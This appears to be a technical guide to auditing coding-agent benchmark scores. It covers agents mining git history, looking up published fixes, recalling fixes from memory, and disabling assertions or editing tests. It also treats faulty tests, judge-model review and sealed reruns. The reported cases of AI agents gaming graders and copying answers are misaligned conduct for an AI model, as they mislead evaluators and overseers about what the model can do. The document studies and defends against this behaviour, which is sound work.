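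The agent's next step usually shows whether it is just browsing the log. If it searches for words from the issue and opens a later commit, it is no longer just browsing. In one CAISI example, Claude Opus 4 searched the log for a string of numbers connected with the issue's tests and found a later commit that changed the test files. CAISI found no run in which Opus 4 had read the reference fix itself, but this run still counts as cheating under the date criterion. Under the skill criterion, an auditor would first have to check whether the patch used anything from that commit, since a changed test can reveal the expected result.

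The strictest published rule avoids such judgements. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) disables `git log` and `git show` where possible. Elsewhere, it marks a passing run as failed if the trajectory contains either command. This rule is simple to apply, but it also fails an agent that used `git log` to learn why someone wrote the faulty line. It would be a particularly poor rule for old trajectories, because their agents may never have been told not to use these commands.

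#### Inspecting installed packages

One of Gui's tasks comes from FFmpeg, a video-processing program. FFmpeg's build script could not link to a library called libdirac because the script used hard-coded linker settings. Every model Gui tested queried the installed packages while working on this task.

Gui's classification puts package searches in its most serious category, because agents elsewhere used them to look for newer copies of the source code. For this task, Gui considers the same searches ordinary engineering, since repairing a build requires knowing how the system is set up. The date criterion could give the wrong answer here, because a test image may contain libraries released after the base commit, and reading their settings would technically be using later information. The auditor should check whether the agent read linker settings for libdirac, which are part of the job, or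 a newer copy of FFmpeg's source code, which would contain the fix.

#### Reading a similar program

Poolside's example is a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task about path tracing, a method of creating images by following rays of light. The agent searched for similar problems and found smallpt, a published path tracer, on its author's website. Smallpt had inspired the task, but the task didn't copy it directly.

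Poolside does not dismiss this as cheating, because recognising that a problem resembles a solved one is an important engineering skill. The instruction Poolside added would not settle whether this is cheating, since smallpt is online but is not a solution specific to the task. An auditor could compare the submitted program with smallpt. If the agent copied most of the code, the pass shows mainly that it can search, but if it took only a formula or the general structure and worked out the rest, it did much of what the task required.

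#### Searching the web without a rule against it

Cybench is a set of security exercises in which the agent must find a secret string called a flag. GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of a flag, and submitted what it found. CAISI's instructions did not forbid looking up solutions, but CAISI counted this as cheating because the pass was not evidence that the agent could attack a system.

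Most web use is less suspicious. In CAISI's evaluations, agents used the internet mainly to install software and sometimes to read documentation. Poolside's agents had legitimate reasons to read the source code of other projects that their tasks depended on. A rule that treated any network access as cheating would flag all of these uses.

#### A rule for counting

The skill criterion works best for deciding which passes to discount, if the auditor writes down the skill before reading the trajectories. For SWE-bench, the skill could be fixing the bug using the issue, the code at the base commit, documentation and other projects, but without any version of the fix or the hidden tests. Under this rule, browsing the history and inspecting packages are legitimate, while using a fix found on the web is gaming even if the prompt allowed web searches.

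Instruction violations are worth counting separately, because an agent can break an instruction without gaining anything. They still matter to anyone who wants to know whether the agent can be trusted to follow rules.

### Memorised fixes

Memorisation also raises scores, but an auditor should count it separately from gaming. CAISI distinguishes it from finding the answer during a run, which can happen even on a task published after the model was trained.

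OpenAI looked for memorised fixes in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, reference fix and tests, and had it question three other models over 15 turns to find out what they remembered. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer to them.

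All three models had memorized some tasks in detail. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and the corrected line of code from the task's identifier alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the affected part of Astropy word for word. GPT-5.2 named the right file, the right function and the new condition to add from a fragment of a Django login task's description.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 produced the exact reference fix, but the model put the new check before the code that looks for a login name under another field, such as an email address, while Django's developers put it after. GPT-5.2's version could therefore turn away people who log in with an email address. The model clearly remembered the fix, but its version might have failed the tests, so recall under questioning doesn't prove that a model passed the tests from memory. OpenAI also published selected examples without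 giving the share of tasks that each model remembered.

An auditor who has only the finished code can compare several models on the same tasks. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs from a specification, splits each file into overlapping sequences of 12 tokens and calculates

containment = sequences shared with the reference code ÷ sequences in the agent's code.

Claude Fable 5's code exceeded 50% similarity on 30 tasks and reached 98.38% on one. Claude Opus 5 exceeded 50% on 25 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 on only two, and eight other models on none. If the specifications left only one natural way to write the code, the other models should have written it that way too. The comparison is therefore better evidence of copying than a single high similarity score, but it doesn't show whether a model remembered the code or looked it up.

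*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes running the same task in several independent sessions. A model that has memorized the fix should give the same answer each time, while the answers of a model that solves the task should vary. The method is unlikely to help with fixes as short as the one for `getmodpath`, because even a model that solves the task has little room to vary its answer.

Memory is harder to identify in a trajectory than lookup, because an agent can recall code without running a command. Ludwig and colleagues count code that an agent writes from memory, but not speculation about what the project's later code might contain. Human reviewers agreed with the judge models about success in 93% of the runs they checked with the network open, but in only 70% with it blocked, when nearly all the supposed successes came from memory. The 34.0% figure is therefore much less certain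 than the figures for web searches.

Some runs include both legitimate recall and cheating. A model in Gui's study recalled that FFmpeg's developers had fixed the bug in its task, and then tried to download their code. Gui would count only the attempted download as cheating.

According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screens three SWE-bench benchmarks for signs of memorisation and leaves the flagged tasks out of its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7. This way, it doesn't have to decide whether the model cheated on them.

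### Tests that reject correct work

Faulty tests can lower a score. OpenAI's February audit also examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular way of writing the code. In a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before the tests start.

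In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, came from a pull request that fixed three issues. Its description covers one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where one would expect to find unfair tests. That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. An agent that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement.

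OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after a similar audit. An automated filter selected 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Coding agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each selected task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

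Three of the four main faults found in that audit lower scores: tests that are too strict, instructions that leave out requirements, and instructions that point to the wrong behaviour. The fourth, tests that check too little, raises scores.

### Tests that accept inadequate work

The engineers in the July audit reported tests that check too little in 9.4% of all SWE-Bench Pro tasks, while the agents reported them in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low because OpenAI's filter drew partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that wrongly accepts a patch produces no failure to investigate.

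METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches written by five models for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They said whether they would merge it and, if not, the main reason why.

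Maintainers sometimes disagree about whether a patch is good, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A rate of 34%, for example, became 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' scores fell by 24.2 percentage points on average, or by 34.9 points without the adjustment.

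This does not measure how often agents game the tests, and flaws in the tests do not explain all of it. Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the problem or because they broke other code, and better tests could catch both. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, which SWE-bench was never designed to test. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after a review. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures may not apply to current models.

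METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The grader had rejected valid work on only one of these issues. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 59.4%, because the two reviews measured different things. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed and checked whether their tests could reject a correct solution. METR asked whether maintainers would accept a particular failed patch, which could be bad even if the test it failed was unfair.

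A quick way to find weak tests is to submit work that can't be right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit with an "agent" that only repeated the instructions back. Any pass showed that the grading was faulty, and the audit found real defects.

### Evidence that separates the causes

The same problem arises when the task description contains the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2024 study in which Aleithan and colleagues examined one agent's apparent successes on SWE-bench. In 32.67% of them, the solution had leaked, and in 31.08% the patch had passed weak tests. The leaked solutions were in the issue's text or comments, according to *Cross-Context Verification*. An agent that reads its own instructions isn't cheating, but its pass is weak evidence that it can fix a bug from an ordinary report.

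| Cause | Effect on the score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Raises it | The agent used a fix it had looked up, wrote code for specific tests or altered the grading |
| Memorisation | Raises it | The patch contains distinctive details of the fix, but the agent never looked them up |
| Answer in the description | Raises it | The issue or its comments contain the solution |
| Weak tests | Raise it | An incomplete patch passes, with no sign of copying or special-casing |
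| Strict tests or faulty instructions | Lower it | A patch that does what the description asks fails |

Gaming is hardest to separate from weak tests, because an agent can game a test only if the test accepts inadequate work. In one of CAISI's examples, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail when keys and values overlapped. The issue suggested removing the duplicates, but the agent left them in place and disabled the assertion, which CAISI counted as cheating. If the agent had removed most of the duplicates but missed an unusual case, the patch would have been an honest mistake, even though the test would have been just as weak.

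Comparing several agents can help distinguish cheating from weak tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests adding stronger tests and seeing which agents' results change. If many agents now fail the same tasks they had passed, the original tests were probably weak. If only one agent does, it may have found its own shortcut, so its trajectories are worth reading.

Several causes can affect the same task. In the Pylint example, an agent is likely to use the name `get_annotation` and pass only if it remembers the developers' fix or has looked it up. OpenAI found that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed for this reason. A strict test can therefore lower one agent's score but not another's, even if both are equally good at fixing bugs.

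## Reviewing trajectories with people and judge models

One run of a 500-task benchmark produces 500 trajectories, and a single trajectory can contain dozens of steps. Few auditors have time to read them all, so they combine text searches, human readers and judge models, which are language models that read trajectories and label those that appear to contain gaming. The work goes in this order:

1. Keep a complete record of every run, including its network requests.
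2. Choose the runs to review.
3. Search them for known patterns.
4. Have a judge model read whole runs.
5. Have people label some of the same runs, and compare their labels with the judge's.
6. Count attempts separately from successful gaming.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is no substitute for reviewing its trajectory. AISI put that question to models that had taken forbidden shortcuts in its security tests, and the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

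### Keeping the record

A trajectory may not contain enough evidence to settle whether an agent gamed the task. Zheng and colleagues had a language model judge whether each of 40 runs involved gaming, given the task description, trajectory and recorded result. It was right 36.4% of the time, worse than a coin toss. It missed 65% of the gamed runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones. These runs may have been harder to judge than usual, because the collection they came from includes deliberately induced gaming.

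For their own labels, the researchers used the trajectory along with three other sources. They checked the grader's source code to see which of the agent's actions could affect the grade, and the outcome record to see whether they had. They also checked the files used to build the task image to see whether the environment had offered an opportunity to game the tests. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) similarly recommends storing the grader's input and result alongside the agent's submission.

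Network requests need their own log because an agent can write a script that downloads a page without printing it, and the trajectory would then show little more than the script running. Poolside started logging requests after its agents had searched the web for fixes. It also found that even simple improvements to the program its staff use to view trajectories helped them notice many more problems.

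### Choosing runs and searching for known patterns

Reviewers need a random sample of runs to estimate how common gaming is, but they find new forms of it faster with a targeted sample. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, describes reviewing runs at intervals during training, with preference given to those that passed the tests or set off an automatic monitor.

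Auditors who only want to know whether a score was earned can review just the passing runs. Those studying the agent's behaviour need to review failing runs too, since some agents try to game a task and still fail it.

A text search is the cheapest way to start. This command, for example, prints every line of a saved trajectory that mentions one of several suspicious actions:

```
grep -nE 'git (log.*--all|show|fsck|cherry-pick)|github\.com|pip download' run.log
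```

The Qwen developers sort what they look for into seven categories. They measured how often each occurred in training runs of a model called Qwen-Turbo, and how often the runs in each category passed:

| Category | What a reviewer looks for | Share of runs | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository-history mining | Searches of the git history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
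| Test-oracle tampering | Edits to tests or expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Edits to the software that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Visible-test overfitting | Code written for the tests the agent can see | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | Changes aimed at how the grader works | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Solution artifact retrieval | Opening a file or patch that contains the solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
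| External fix lookup | Searching outside the repository for the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |

Of all runs, 59.99% passed. Runs in the first five categories passed less often, probably in part because the developers had already removed later commits and cut network access for many tasks. Stuck agents may also have been more likely to try these methods. So the 30% figure for visible-test overfitting doesn't mean that 30% of passes were undeserved. Retrieving a solution was rarer, but those runs passed about 12 percentage points more often than average, so they are the first ones to read.

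Text searches produce many false alarms. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on a small coding model, describes a second stage in which a judge model reads each run that the search flagged. The judge is told that most of these runs are false positives and that it should discard those. One run that the judge confirmed as effective gaming was a 64-step attempt at a Django task.

This kind of search can also miss gaming that involves no distinctive command, such as special-casing. To find it, a judge has to read runs that no search has flagged.

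### Having a judge model read whole runs

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes judges that use a separate list of known cheating methods for each benchmark. Each method has examples of what to flag and what not to flag, and a general "other" category covers anything new. Three models read each trajectory. For each suspected case, they return a category, a justification, a confidence score from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person can go straight to them. CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

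CAISI started with judge models that flagged too much, such as every internet search, because discarding false alarms is easier than finding cases that nobody flagged. People then read the flagged runs, and CAISI used their findings to tighten the judges' instructions. Disagreements between judges often pointed to an unclear rule. CAISI also saved the human labels to test later versions of the judges. It has since contributed these methods to a joint guide with AISI and other evaluators, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

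Ludwig and colleagues had their three judges vote instead. Each judge decides whether the agent succeeded, tried without success or did not try in each of four categories, which are looking up the original project online, searching the local git history, reproducing code from memory, and anything else. A search counts as successful only if it plausibly helped the agent. The majority decides the overall verdict, and if all three judges disagree, the run counts as an unsuccessful attempt.

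The choice of judge model can matter a great deal, but a model that fails with one set of instructions may work with another. Auditors therefore need to test the combination they plan to use. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which used a judge to check agents' written reasoning, found that DeepSeek V4 Flash often failed to return answers in a usable form, and the researchers eventually chose the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Ludwig and colleagues used a version of the same DeepSeek model on their panel, and fewer than 0.6% of the panel's answers were unusable.

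### Whether to tell the judge the result

Ludwig and colleagues' instructions to the judges omit whether the agent passed. The main reason to hide the result is that knowing it could change how a judge interprets the same behaviour. Suppose an agent opens a later commit and then writes a somewhat similar patch. A judge may call this successful copying if it knows the patch passed, but decide the commit was no help if it knows the patch failed. A comparison of gaming in passing and failing runs would then partly reflect the judge's assumptions.

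CAISI tells its judges whether the agent succeeded, because they had trouble working this out from the trajectory. It also shows them the intended solution, which greatly reduced false alarms on security exercises. The secret string in these exercises can be hidden in many ways, so a judge may mistake an unusual but intended route for cheating.

An auditor can get most of both benefits by splitting the work. The judge labels the agent's behaviour without knowing the result, and a program then matches those labels with the grader's record to find the gamed runs that passed. The auditor also has to decide whether to show the judge the reference fix. Seeing it helps the judge recognise copied details in a long patch, but with a one-line fix, such as the one for `getmodpath`, the judge could mistake an honest match for copying.

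### Comparing judges with human reviewers

*EvilGenie*, which Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld published in November 2025, compares judge models with two simpler ways to detect gaming. Three coding agents each attempted 154 hard contest problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and checked whether the agent had changed or deleted the test files. They also gave judge models the problem and the agent's final code, but not the tests or the trajectory. People then reviewed the submissions that any of these methods flagged.

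The held-out tests did not reliably detect gaming or shortcuts. Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one, and human reviewers classed only seven as gaming. The researchers separately counted three more that used crude shortcuts, such as printing 0 for every large input. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three other submissions used shortcuts but passed all the visible and held-out tests.

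A check for changed test files found six cases, all from Google's Gemini agent, and none gained it an undeserved pass. In five, it deleted the test files after its code had passed. In the sixth, it edited the test script, but its code also passed with the original script.

The judges did better. On 308 submissions from the other two agents, GPT-5 missed two of the 12 cases of gaming that people had confirmed and wrongly flagged three other submissions. Four of these five mistakes involved problems whose tests were wrong or rejected some correct answers. In both missed cases, the agent had written code to satisfy a wrong test, but GPT-5 did not have access to the tests and classified the code as an honest error.

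The true error rates may be higher, because people checked only some of the unflagged submissions and could have overlooked gaming that every method missed. Contest problems are also short, and *EvilGenie* notes that the judges in ImpossibleBench did much worse on SWE-bench than on contest problems.

#### A harder test for judges

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested judges on longer records. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 249 honest trajectories and 268 that contain gaming. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all 517, with instructions to make the gaming subtle, and three software engineers checked them.

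GPT-5.2 was the best judge. It scored 45% when it read one trajectory at a time and 63% when it could compare several. These percentages are easy to misread as the share of gaming that it caught. They are macro F1 scores, which also fall when a judge flags honest runs. For each label, gamed or honest, F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the judge's labels that are right and recall is the share of the true cases it finds. Macro F1 is the average for the two labels. With equal numbers of gamed and honest runs, tossing a coin would score about 50%, and calling every run honest would score about 33%. A score of 45% is therefore poor. Claude Opus 4.5 had the opposite problem to an overzealous judge. It never flagged an honest run when reading them singly, but it missed most of the gaming.

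Comparing runs probably helps because unusual behaviour stands out beside ordinary work. An auditor with several runs of the same task can give them to the judge together. The judges did better when more of the runs in a group were honest, so grouping only suspicious runs would lose some of this benefit.

Deshpande and colleagues also examined why judges missed cases. Some judges accepted a shortcut because the user in the conversation had approved it. Others took an agent's openness about a poor solution as a sign that it had not cheated. This second error could matter with a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which often labelled its special cases in comments.

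#### What 87.8% agreement means

Ludwig and colleagues compared their panel's verdicts with human labels on 400 runs of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one for each of 100 tasks in four settings. The panel agreed with people in 87.8% of cases on whether the agent had attempted a shortcut, and in 82.3% on whether a shortcut had succeeded. The overall figures conceal large differences between the settings. Out of 100 runs in each, the panel and the human reviewers found these numbers of successful shortcuts:

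| Setting | Flagged by the panel | Found by people | Found by both | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network open, usual instructions | 91 | 88 | 86 | 93% |
| Network blocked, usual instructions | 30 | 24 | 12 | 70% |
| Network open, outside help forbidden | 10 | 33 | 10 | 77% |
| Network blocked, outside help forbidden | 6 | 11 | 3 | 89% |

The last row shows that agreement can be misleading. The panel and the reviewers agreed on 89 runs, but in 86 of those neither had found a successful shortcut. The reviewers confirmed only three of the panel's six flags and found eight cases that it had missed. The results for attempts in this setting were similar, with the reviewers confirming four of the panel's 11 flags.

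The third row also raises doubts about the panel's low rates when the instructions forbade outside help, since people found more than three times as many successes as the panel did. However, the researchers had favoured tasks on which the verdicts differed between settings, so these 100 tasks were not a purely random sample. The first two authors divided the labelling between them, and only one of them labelled each run, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed. One of the judges was also the model under review, which might have made it more lenient.

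Agreement among judges is even weaker evidence. In TRACE, the three best models gave the same label 90.9% of the time, although none was very accurate. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark with shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, found that two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled a small set of mostly difficult cases without seeing the judges' verdicts. The judges had agreed with each other on 23 of those cases, and people disagreed with them on five of the 23.

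### False flags and published cheating rates

Even an accurate judge can produce many false flags when gaming is rare. Consider a hypothetical review of 1,000 runs in which 5% involve gaming. The judge is right 95% of the time on both gamed and honest runs:

| | Runs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 50 | about 48 | about 2 |
| Honest | 950 | about 48 | about 902 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 95 | about 905 |

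Half the flags are false, because the judge's 5% error rate applies to 19 times as many honest runs as gamed ones. If the auditor published the share of runs flagged as the cheating rate, it would be 9.5%, almost twice the true rate. An agent that never gamed a test would still have a published rate of 5%.

False flags also shrink the apparent differences between agents. If a second agent gamed 1% of its runs, the same judge would flag 5.9%. The first agent's published rate would be only 1.6 times as high, even though it games the tests five times as often.

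Real judges also produce a large share of false flags when gaming is rare. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 wrongly flagged only about 1% of the submissions without gaming, but those made up about a quarter of its flags. The paper also quotes error rates from METR's study of GPT-5, which found gaming in 18 of 789 runs. METR's judge missed 16.7% of gamed runs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the others. If these rates held across all 789 runs, the judge would flag about 50, and only 15 of those would contain gaming.

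The problem nearly disappears when gaming is common. Jain found at Cursor that one model had gamed 63% of its passes. If an agent gamed that share of the runs under review, about 97% of the hypothetical judge's flags would be correct. A high published rate can therefore be credible even if the judge is fairly inaccurate, but a rate of a few percent is weak evidence until people have checked the flags.

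Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges made independent errors, a majority would wrongly flag an honest run only 0.7% of the time, which would cut the 48 false flags to about seven. But TRACE and *BAITBENCH* suggest that models often make the same mistakes, so a real panel would help less.

It's also possible to correct the rate arithmetically. If *s* is the share of gamed runs that a judge flags and *f* is the share of honest runs that it flags, then

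true rate = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*).

In the hypothetical review, this gives (9.5% − 5%) ÷ (95% − 5%) = 5%. The auditor has to measure *s* and *f* on similar runs, because both can vary greatly between settings. With the network open and the usual instructions, Ludwig and colleagues' panel flagged 98% of the successes that people found, but it flagged only 30% when the instructions forbade outside help.

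Checking every flag by hand removes the false ones but doesn't find gaming that the judge missed. In the hypothetical review, about two gamed runs remain among the 905 unflagged ones, and a person who read 100 of those at random would probably find neither. To measure how much a judge misses, an auditor needs a separate set of runs known to contain gaming.

### Counting attempts and successes separately

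CAISI's review of its own logs shows that the number of cheating cases depends heavily on how cheating is defined. People confirmed every successful case before CAISI reported it, so the published rates are lower bounds. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report a rate of 0.3% on the Cybench security exercises. The highest rate was 4.8%, on a private version of CVE-Bench, where agents sometimes crashed the target server by flooding it with data when they were supposed to exploit a particular weakness.

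Rates that combine several models can hide differences between them. CAISI reported a 0.2% rate of disabling checks on SWE-bench Verified. That would fit o4-mini's five cases divided by the total runs of five models, but o4-mini's own rate was 1%.

Attempts to game the tests were much more common than successes. Every model guessed at the secret string in at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini edited test files in eight tasks, but this didn't raise its score because the grader restored the files before running them. Lowering a model's score for these failed attempts would be a mistake, but they show what a model might do on a benchmark with a weaker grader.

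The Qwen developers also separate the two. They report the share of runs that triggered their monitor, the share that triggered it and passed, and the share that passed without triggering it. The last two add up to the ordinary resolved rate. On SWE-bench Verified, they compared Qwen-Turbo after ordinary training with the same model after training in which gaming reduced its reward:

| Training | Triggered the monitor | Triggered it and passed | Passed without triggering it | All passes |
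|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 51.49% | 41.35% | 36.49% | 77.84% |
| With the monitor | 2.13% | 0.70% | 64.98% | 65.68% |

With the monitor's penalty, the resolved rate fell by 12 points, but the rate of passes that did not trigger the monitor rose by 28 points. That rise probably exaggerates the improvement in ability, since the first model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't used a shortcut. The same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so a model that had learned to game tasks in ways the monitor didn't recognise would appear honest in this table.

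### Gaming that reviewers miss

Judge models are best at finding forms of gaming that someone has described to them. Poolside's first judges looked only for forms its staff had already identified, which made the judges' accuracy easier to check but prevented them from discovering new forms. Poolside therefore has people and other models read samples without a fixed list. Similarly, the Qwen developers add new patterns to their monitor as training continues.

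AISI has people review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations. To the best of its knowledge, its reported results contain no undetected cheating. This review is more thorough than the checks most benchmark scores receive, but reviewers may not recognise every instance of cheating.

A suspicious command can also have an innocent purpose. Ludwig and colleagues told their judges to treat any attempt to reach the project's online repository as cheating, even if the agent was only trying to check its own work. This rule makes labels more consistent, but the count of cheating runs then includes some in which the agent had already solved the problem.

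Memorised fixes are the hardest to find. Ludwig and colleagues' judges had to rely on the agent's written reasoning, so they could identify a recalled fix only when the agent mentioned recalling it.

Agents can also claim to remember code they have never seen. With the network blocked, the panel concluded that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had successfully used recalled code in 24.0% of its runs on DeepSWE, whose reference fixes were never merged into the public projects. The model may have remembered related code from those projects, or the judges may have believed it when it claimed to remember something. The panel found no successful recall by the other two agents on the same tasks.

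## Rerunning the benchmark with the leaks closed

A trajectory can show that an agent copied a fix, but not whether it could have solved the task without copying. An evaluator can find that out by rerunning the agent on the same tasks in a sealed environment, without the later repository history and with little or no network access. In June 2026, Cursor published both an audit of trajectories and a sealed rerun. Counting every copied pass as a failure would have left the agent with a score of about 32%, but it scored 73% in the sealed rerun.

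### Cursor's audit and rerun

Jain had an auditing agent read 731 SWE-Bench Pro trajectories by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The auditor saw each task's description and the full trajectory, but not whether the run had passed. It found that Opus 4.8 looked up the fix on the web in 57% of runs and took it from the git history in 9%. Of the runs that passed, 63% relied on a retrieved fix.

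Cursor then built a stricter harness. Before each run, it deleted the `.git` folder and created a new repository with a single commit. It restored the original history only for grading. The harness also blocked all network connections except to an approved list of package registries, so agents could still install software.

In this harness, Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, down from 87.1%. Composer 2.5 dropped from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

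Cursor sells Composer 2.5, which competes with Anthropic's models, so it could gain from showing that a rival's score was inflated. It also promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, as an alternative to tasks from public repositories. But the largest drop in the study was for Cursor's own model, a result the company would probably have left out if it were trying to embarrass its competitors. Jain also says that Cursor doesn't treat Composer's standard SWE-Bench Pro score as reliable.

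Cursor measured the 87.1% itself, with web access and old task images. Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark, according to LLM Stats, a website that compiles model scores. Gupta and colleagues got 68.5% with internet access disabled and the later history still in place. Cursor's study therefore shows how much retrieval can raise a score in an open harness, but not that Anthropic's published score was 14 points too high.

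### Earned passes and unaided ability

Cursor's percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of tasks:

| Result for Opus 4.8 | Tasks | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with the leaks open | 637 | 87.1% |
| Of these, passed with a retrieved fix | 401 | 55% |
| Of these, passed without one | 236 | 32% |
| Passed in the sealed rerun | 534 | 73.0% |

The agent had retrieved the fix for about 401 of the tasks it passed, but closing the leaks lowered its score by only about 103 tasks. So in many cases it had copied a fix for a bug it could have fixed itself. An agent that copies the one-line change from the developers' commit for `getmodpath` has not earned the pass, even though it would probably have found the faulty call without that commit.

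The 32% is an estimate of how much the agent solved on its own in the original run. Tasks on which it used a retrieved fix don't count toward that figure, however easy they were. The rerun estimates how much the agent can solve without access to the fix, which was 73%. That result doesn't show how the agent got its original score, because an agent that had copied nothing could also have scored 73% in the rerun.

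The 73% is more useful to someone choosing an agent for private code, where no fix exists to copy. The number of copied passes matters more when deciding whether the original 87.1% was a fair result. The 32% relies on the auditor's labels, which Jain does not compare with human ones. The 73% comes from the grader, so mistakes by the auditor would not change it.

It is also possible to estimate how many of the copied passes the agent could have earned:

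share that held up = (sealed passes − original passes without retrieval) ÷ original passes with retrieval.

This gives (534 − 236) ÷ 401, or about 74%. It assumes that the 236 tasks passed again and the tasks that failed the first time failed again. Jain gives only totals, so nobody outside Cursor can check either assumption. But even if all 94 or so original failures had passed in the rerun, at least 204 of the 401 copied passes, about half, would still have held up.

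### How many copied passes hold up

Dan and colleagues measured this directly. Their frontier model had copied the fix in 351 of its passes, and 237 of those (68%) were still passes with GitHub blocked. This is close to the estimate of 74% for Opus 4.8.

Some of the other 114 tasks might have failed even with GitHub open, because an agent's results vary between runs. A count that starts with only passes can only go down, so it's better to count changes in both directions. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the benchmark that Dan and colleagues cite, counted both. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. If chance alone had caused the changes, the two numbers would have been much closer.

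The share of a score that remains after the leaks are closed can be far lower on harder tasks. The benchmark Commit0 removes code from a repository and requires agents to rewrite it. *Hodoscope* (2026), a study of monitoring methods, found that the original code was still in the git history and that some agents had copied it. After the maintainers removed the old history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

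The model's running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, as one would expect if it now had to write the code itself. The score probably fell so far because rewriting large parts of a program is harder than fixing one bug. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction for passes obtained by copying and has to rerun the tasks.

### The effect on apparent progress

If newer models retrieve fixes more often than older ones, an open benchmark exaggerates how much they have improved. Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual show the size of the effect:

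| Model and effort setting | Standard harness | Sealed harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.5% | 74.4% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

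From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, both at maximum effort, the score rose by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by only 6.0 in the sealed one. The newer model is still better, but about 60% of the apparent improvement disappeared with the leaks closed.

Sealing the environment also changed the ranking. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth in the standard harness to last in the sealed one, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from fifteenth to eighth. Higher effort settings also helped less in the sealed harness. Raising Opus 4.8's effort from low to maximum added 11.7 points in the standard harness and 7.7 in the sealed one.

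Losing the ability to look up fixes probably explains most of Opus 4.8's drop, given how often it copied them on SWE-Bench Pro. Restricting the network also cuts agents off from documentation, which could explain part of the drop, since Opus 4.8 may have made better use of it than Opus 4.6 did. But Opus 4.6 scored almost the same in both harnesses, so the tasks evidently remained workable without the web.

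### Different drops for the same model

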